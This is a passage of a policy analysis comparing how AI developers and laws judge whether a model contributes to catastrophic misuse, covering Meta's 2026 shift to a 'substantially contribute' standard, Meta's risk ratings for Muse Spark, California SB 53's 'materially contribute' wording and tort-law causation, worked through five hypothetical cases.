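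If no developer wants to act alone, the natural remedy is a rule that binds them all. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since set out principles for AI legislation. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI depends heavily on the safeguards developers choose, rather than being fixed.

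### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra.

In November, Techkoll's AI-written Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The item links the news to criticism of Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. That link would fit the threshold for automated AI research better than a decision to match a rival's weaker safeguards, but it is weak evidence for either explanation.

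The lack of announcements is most informative about OpenAI, because it has promised to acknowledge any adjustment under its clause. A company could also avoid stronger safeguards without lowering any, by comparing its model with rivals' when it sets the risk level. Meta's rating of Code World Model and OpenAI's release of gpt-oss both relied partly on such comparisons. Neither company needed an exception, because each had judged its model to be below the level that requires stronger safeguards.

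## Material contribution, and the standards compared on the same cases

Under a material-contribution standard, a model counts as contributing to a harm if it is a substantial factor, even if the attacker could have caused the harm without it. Similarly, a getaway driver contributes to a robbery even if another driver was available. A rival's equally good model therefore doesn't excuse a developer, although it can under the uniqueness test or a baseline that includes existing AI. California wrote a standard of this kind into law in September 2025, and Meta adopted one in April 2026.

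### Meta's new primary standard

Meta's revision of 7 April 2026 replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the primary standard for its two upper risk levels. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor in a given outcome", but Meta does not define "material". Meta still defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor", but it deleted the words about a scenario that would not occur without this particular model. The definition therefore leaves open whether Meta's model can still be uniquely enabling if a rival's model could enable the same harm.

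| Level | What puts a model there | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
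| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | "Release" | "Deploy" |

High and Critical now differ mainly in when the model could contribute. Meta's Critical level for chemical and biological weapons includes help that a model could give an attacker before its release, if someone stole its weights or misused it inside the company.

In 2025, a model that enabled a scenario fitted none of Meta's levels if a rival's model could do the same. Under the revision, such a model is High, because it can be a material factor whether or not the attacker had another option.

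Meta also softened the prescribed response when it widened the test. This is partly a change in presentation, since the 2025 framework already allowed Meta to release a High model after reducing the risk to Moderate, and to resume work on a Critical model once it had adequate mitigations. But the default has changed from stopping until safeguards exist to proceeding with safeguards in place. Meta is also inconsistent about how much protection a Critical model needs. Its table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the main text requires safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate or lower.

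Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous". That fairly describes the test, which more models will meet, but is less obviously true of the responses. The changes to the test and the responses fit together. Stopping work on every model that makes a material contribution would mean giving up a lot, especially where attackers have alternatives, whereas a developer can feasibly put safeguards on many models. Meta may have had this in mind, but its change log gives no reason for the new standard.

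### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta applied the standard to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model High for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards.

The most direct evidence came from 44 tasks that Meta designed with the AI company Faculty and outside specialists. Each task represents a bottleneck for attackers, and experts wrote a marking scheme for each. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least half the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%. It also ran the tasks on three open-weight models, which it did not name. The table shows the number of tasks on which each model was at least "possibly enabling".

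| Bottlenecks | Muse Spark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 13 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 4 of 14 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Model C has smaller totals because Meta left out the tasks the model refused. None of the models had internet access or other tools, so a real attacker might get better results from any of them.

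Muse Spark reached the standard on 30 of the 44 tasks and Model A on 29. On these tasks, Muse Spark added very little to what anyone could already download, and its capability was not unique. Meta still rated it High because the company could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to one of Meta's threat scenarios. Meta said it had focused mainly on the model's absolute performance. The comparison is also less exact than it looks, because Meta used Model A to grade every answer, including Model A's own.

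Meta had reasoned differently about Code World Model, which it judged unlikely to add much because other available models scored as well or better in biology. However, comparing the two ratings does not isolate the effect of the standards. Muse Spark is far more capable, scoring 49.7% on the virology troubleshooting test compared with Code World Model's 23.8%. For Muse Spark, Meta also put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, which makes a High rating more likely under any standard.

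Meta added safeguards, including refusals, measures against persistent misuse and monitoring of users' behaviour over time, then judged the remaining risk Moderate or lower and released the model in its assistant. Meta AI refused 86.7% of the virology questions that biosecurity specialists had said a model should refuse. GPT-5.4 refused 8.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.2% and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 none, though Meta tested these rivals without the extra protections that their own consumer apps may have. An attacker could take many of the refused questions to another model, so Meta's refusals prevent less harm than they would if its rivals refused too. A uniqueness test would give Meta no reason to refuse these questions, but its 2026 standard requires it to protect the model regardless.

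The next version provides an even clearer example. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that Meta could not rule out a High rating for cybersecurity either. Yet the model trailed both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on hacking benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 92.9% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| CyberGym | 59.0% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
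| CyScenarioBench | 0.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |

A developer that compared Muse Spark 1.1 only with the best models already available would probably have concluded from these results that it added no risk. Meta again added safeguards, judged the remaining risk Moderate or lower, and released the model in its assistant and to outside software developers.

### Material contribution in law

California's SB 53 makes contribution part of its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

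- given "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The Act does not define "materially contribute", but it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in "a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Other companies' chatbots therefore don't count as alternative sources, even if anyone can download them. A library book counts, and a specialised AI program that only designs proteins might too.

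California's baseline for information therefore excludes general-purpose AI but includes new human publications. A textbook published next year would count, but an open-weight model released next year would not. A California Legislature analysis lists the exemption among the bill's amendments and summarises it more loosely, as covering information that matches "a publicly available source". Under that wording, a developer could have argued that a downloadable model was such a source, but the enacted text rules this out.

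The exemption covers only information, so it would not protect a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. It also may not cover advice about why a particular experiment failed, because that advice may have no public equivalent. Another exemption covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

SB 53 doesn't ban models that meet its definition, and it leaves large developers to define the thresholds in their own frameworks. A developer can therefore keep an uplift-based threshold, as long as its framework addresses the risks the Act covers.

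MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, described New York's law for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, as similar to the final version of SB 53 while the Act was awaiting the governor's signature. New York has since finalised the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, April 2026). MultiState's comparison follows a summary of SB 53's publication, reporting and whistleblower rules, so it is evidence that the two laws impose similar duties, but not that they share a test of how much a model must contribute.

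The idea resembles the "substantial factor" test in American tort law. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), the American Law Institute's influential summary of that law, conduct counts as a cause if it was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm, even if there were others. California's standard jury instruction adds that the factor must be more than remote or trivial. The test helps in cases such as the two merging fires, where neither Ann nor Ben counts as a cause under the but-for test.

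The Restatement kept the but-for test, however. Conduct was generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, unless two active forces were each enough to cause the harm. Two fires burning towards a house fit this exception, but a rival's model that the attacker never opened can hardly be called an active force. The American Law Institute dropped the phrase "substantial factor" from its test of factual cause in the Restatement (Third) (2010), after the phrase had caused confusion.

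A court that applied the whole tort test to SB 53 might therefore excuse a model that the attacker could easily have replaced. The Act's structure suggests otherwise. If nothing available elsewhere could count as a material contribution, the Act would have little need for a separate exemption for public information, or for the words that exclude foundation models from that exemption.

### Whether "material" can be measured

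The main objection to the standard is that it doesn't specify how much help counts as "material". Someone planning an attack might use a search engine, an online map and a translation program, and would find the work harder without any one of them. If "material" only means more than trivial, all three could qualify, and so could an AI model that only does what they can already do. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting public information, but Meta's definition has no equivalent exemption.

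"Significant" uplift is vague too, but a number for it would at least clearly measure the rise from b to w. It is uncertain what a number for material contribution would measure. Meta says its biological evaluations are designed to detect "a material increase in risk", which is a comparison with what would happen otherwise. Being a material factor in an outcome does not require such a comparison. The control group in Meta's uplift studies may use existing AI models, so a study could find no increase in risk from a model that was still a material factor in an attack.

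Developers can reply that expert judgement and tests keep the standard within reasonable bounds. Meta's framework gives examples of what would make a model High for cybersecurity, such as completing an attack on a realistic corporate network within ten attempts without setting off standard defences, or producing a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. A search engine can't do either. In chemistry, Model B reached the "possibly enabling" standard on none of the 15 tasks and Muse Spark reached it on ten, so experts could reasonably treat the two differently without agreeing on an exact limit.

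The reply is weaker for models in between. Muse Spark was at least "possibly enabling" on half of the biological tasks but "likely enabling" on only 31%, so a developer could describe the same results as worrying or moderate depending on which threshold it chose. Meta found that experts sometimes disagreed about the design of the tasks, the marking criteria and the score at which a model would help a real attacker. They disagreed so much about which errors would ruin an attempt that Meta left these "critical failures" out of its reported results.

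An uplift trial could also help by showing that people do no better with a model than with a search engine. But it would need to be large, because even the 153-person laboratory trial was inconclusive.

Courts also work with terms that have no unit, such as "reasonable care". They manage because judges explain their decisions in public, both sides can argue their case, and later courts have to take earlier rulings into account. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and nobody outside the company has to agree. Published reports like the one on Muse Spark at least let outsiders check whether Meta treats similar results alike.

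### Five cases

Suppose novices succeed at an attack 1% of the time without AI, and a developer tracks the scenario in which at least 10% of them succeed. The developer's uplift threshold is a rise of 5 percentage points. The specialised tool in the fourth row is an ordinary program that novices can get but cannot use alone. An earlier AI model helps with the attack only in the second row, and novices can use that model freely.

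| Model under test | Is the threat net new? | Is the model unique? | Uplift, pre-AI baseline | Uplift, post-AI baseline | Does it contribute materially? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to take novices from 1% to 20% | Yes | Yes | 19 points: crosses | 19 points: crosses | Yes |
| An equal model, a month later | Yes | No | 19 points: crosses | 0 points: does not cross | Yes |
| A model that takes them from 1% to 3% | Yes | No | 2 points: does not cross | 2 points: does not cross | Arguable |
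| A model that takes them from 1% to 20%, but only with a specialised tool | Yes | Yes | 19 points, or 0 if tested without the tool | 19 points, or 0 if tested without the tool | Yes |
| A model that repeats a textbook, taking them from 1% to 1.1% | Yes | No | 0.1 points: does not cross | 0.1 points: does not cross | No |

The net-new column is the same in every row because the test applies to the threat, not the model. Novices can't reach 10% without general-purpose AI, so the developer should track the scenario even when it is testing a harmless model. If the scenario were instead any successful attack by a novice, the threat would not be new, because 1% already succeed. Under Meta's 2025 criterion, which did not exclude AI from existing tools, the answer in the second row would become "No".

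All the standards agree about the first capable model, although a very strict reader could deny that the model uniquely enables the harm, since one novice in a hundred would have succeeded without it. The scenario's 10% level avoids this problem.

The standards differ most sharply when a developer releases a model equal to one released a month earlier. The uniqueness test and the post-AI baseline measure what would change if the developer withheld only this model, which is nothing while the earlier one remains available. The pre-AI baseline and the material contribution standard measure what the model does for an attacker who uses it. SB 53's exemption would not help the later developer, because the earlier model is also a foundation model.

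A developer that relies on the zero in the post-AI column ignores the harm the two companies could prevent by acting together. A developer that relies on material contribution learns that its model needs safeguards, but not how much harm they would prevent. If ten companies released equal models, all ten would contribute materially, but attackers' chance of success would still be 20%.

A model that raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3% adds 2 percentage points, which is below the developer's threshold. It also triples the rate, so a limit on the ratio could reverse that verdict. The model cannot uniquely enable the scenario, because the scenario remains out of reach even with the model's help.

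Material contribution is hard to judge because the answer depends on whether one counts attempts or successes. If the model never spoils an attempt that would have worked without it, it turns failure into success for only two of every hundred novices who use it, but those two are among only three who succeed. Civil courts usually ask whether something was more likely than not a cause, and the model would meet that test for any one of these successful attacks. SB 53 might still exclude it, because 97% of novices fail even with the model, so its help may not be "expert-level assistance".

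**The model that needs a specialised tool.** The disagreement here comes from the test rather than the standards. The tool is useless alone, so the control group succeeds 1% of the time with or without it. If the group with the model doesn't get the tool, the trial will show no uplift and the developer may conclude that the model is safe. Meta tries to avoid this error by testing models with software that attackers could add, and it may also test them combined with other models. The uniqueness test and material contribution both count the model's contribution, even though the model achieves nothing alone.

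**The textbook model** doesn't count under any standard used to judge the model. It saves a novice some searching, which explains the small rise, and SB 53 exempts the information because the textbook is publicly accessible.
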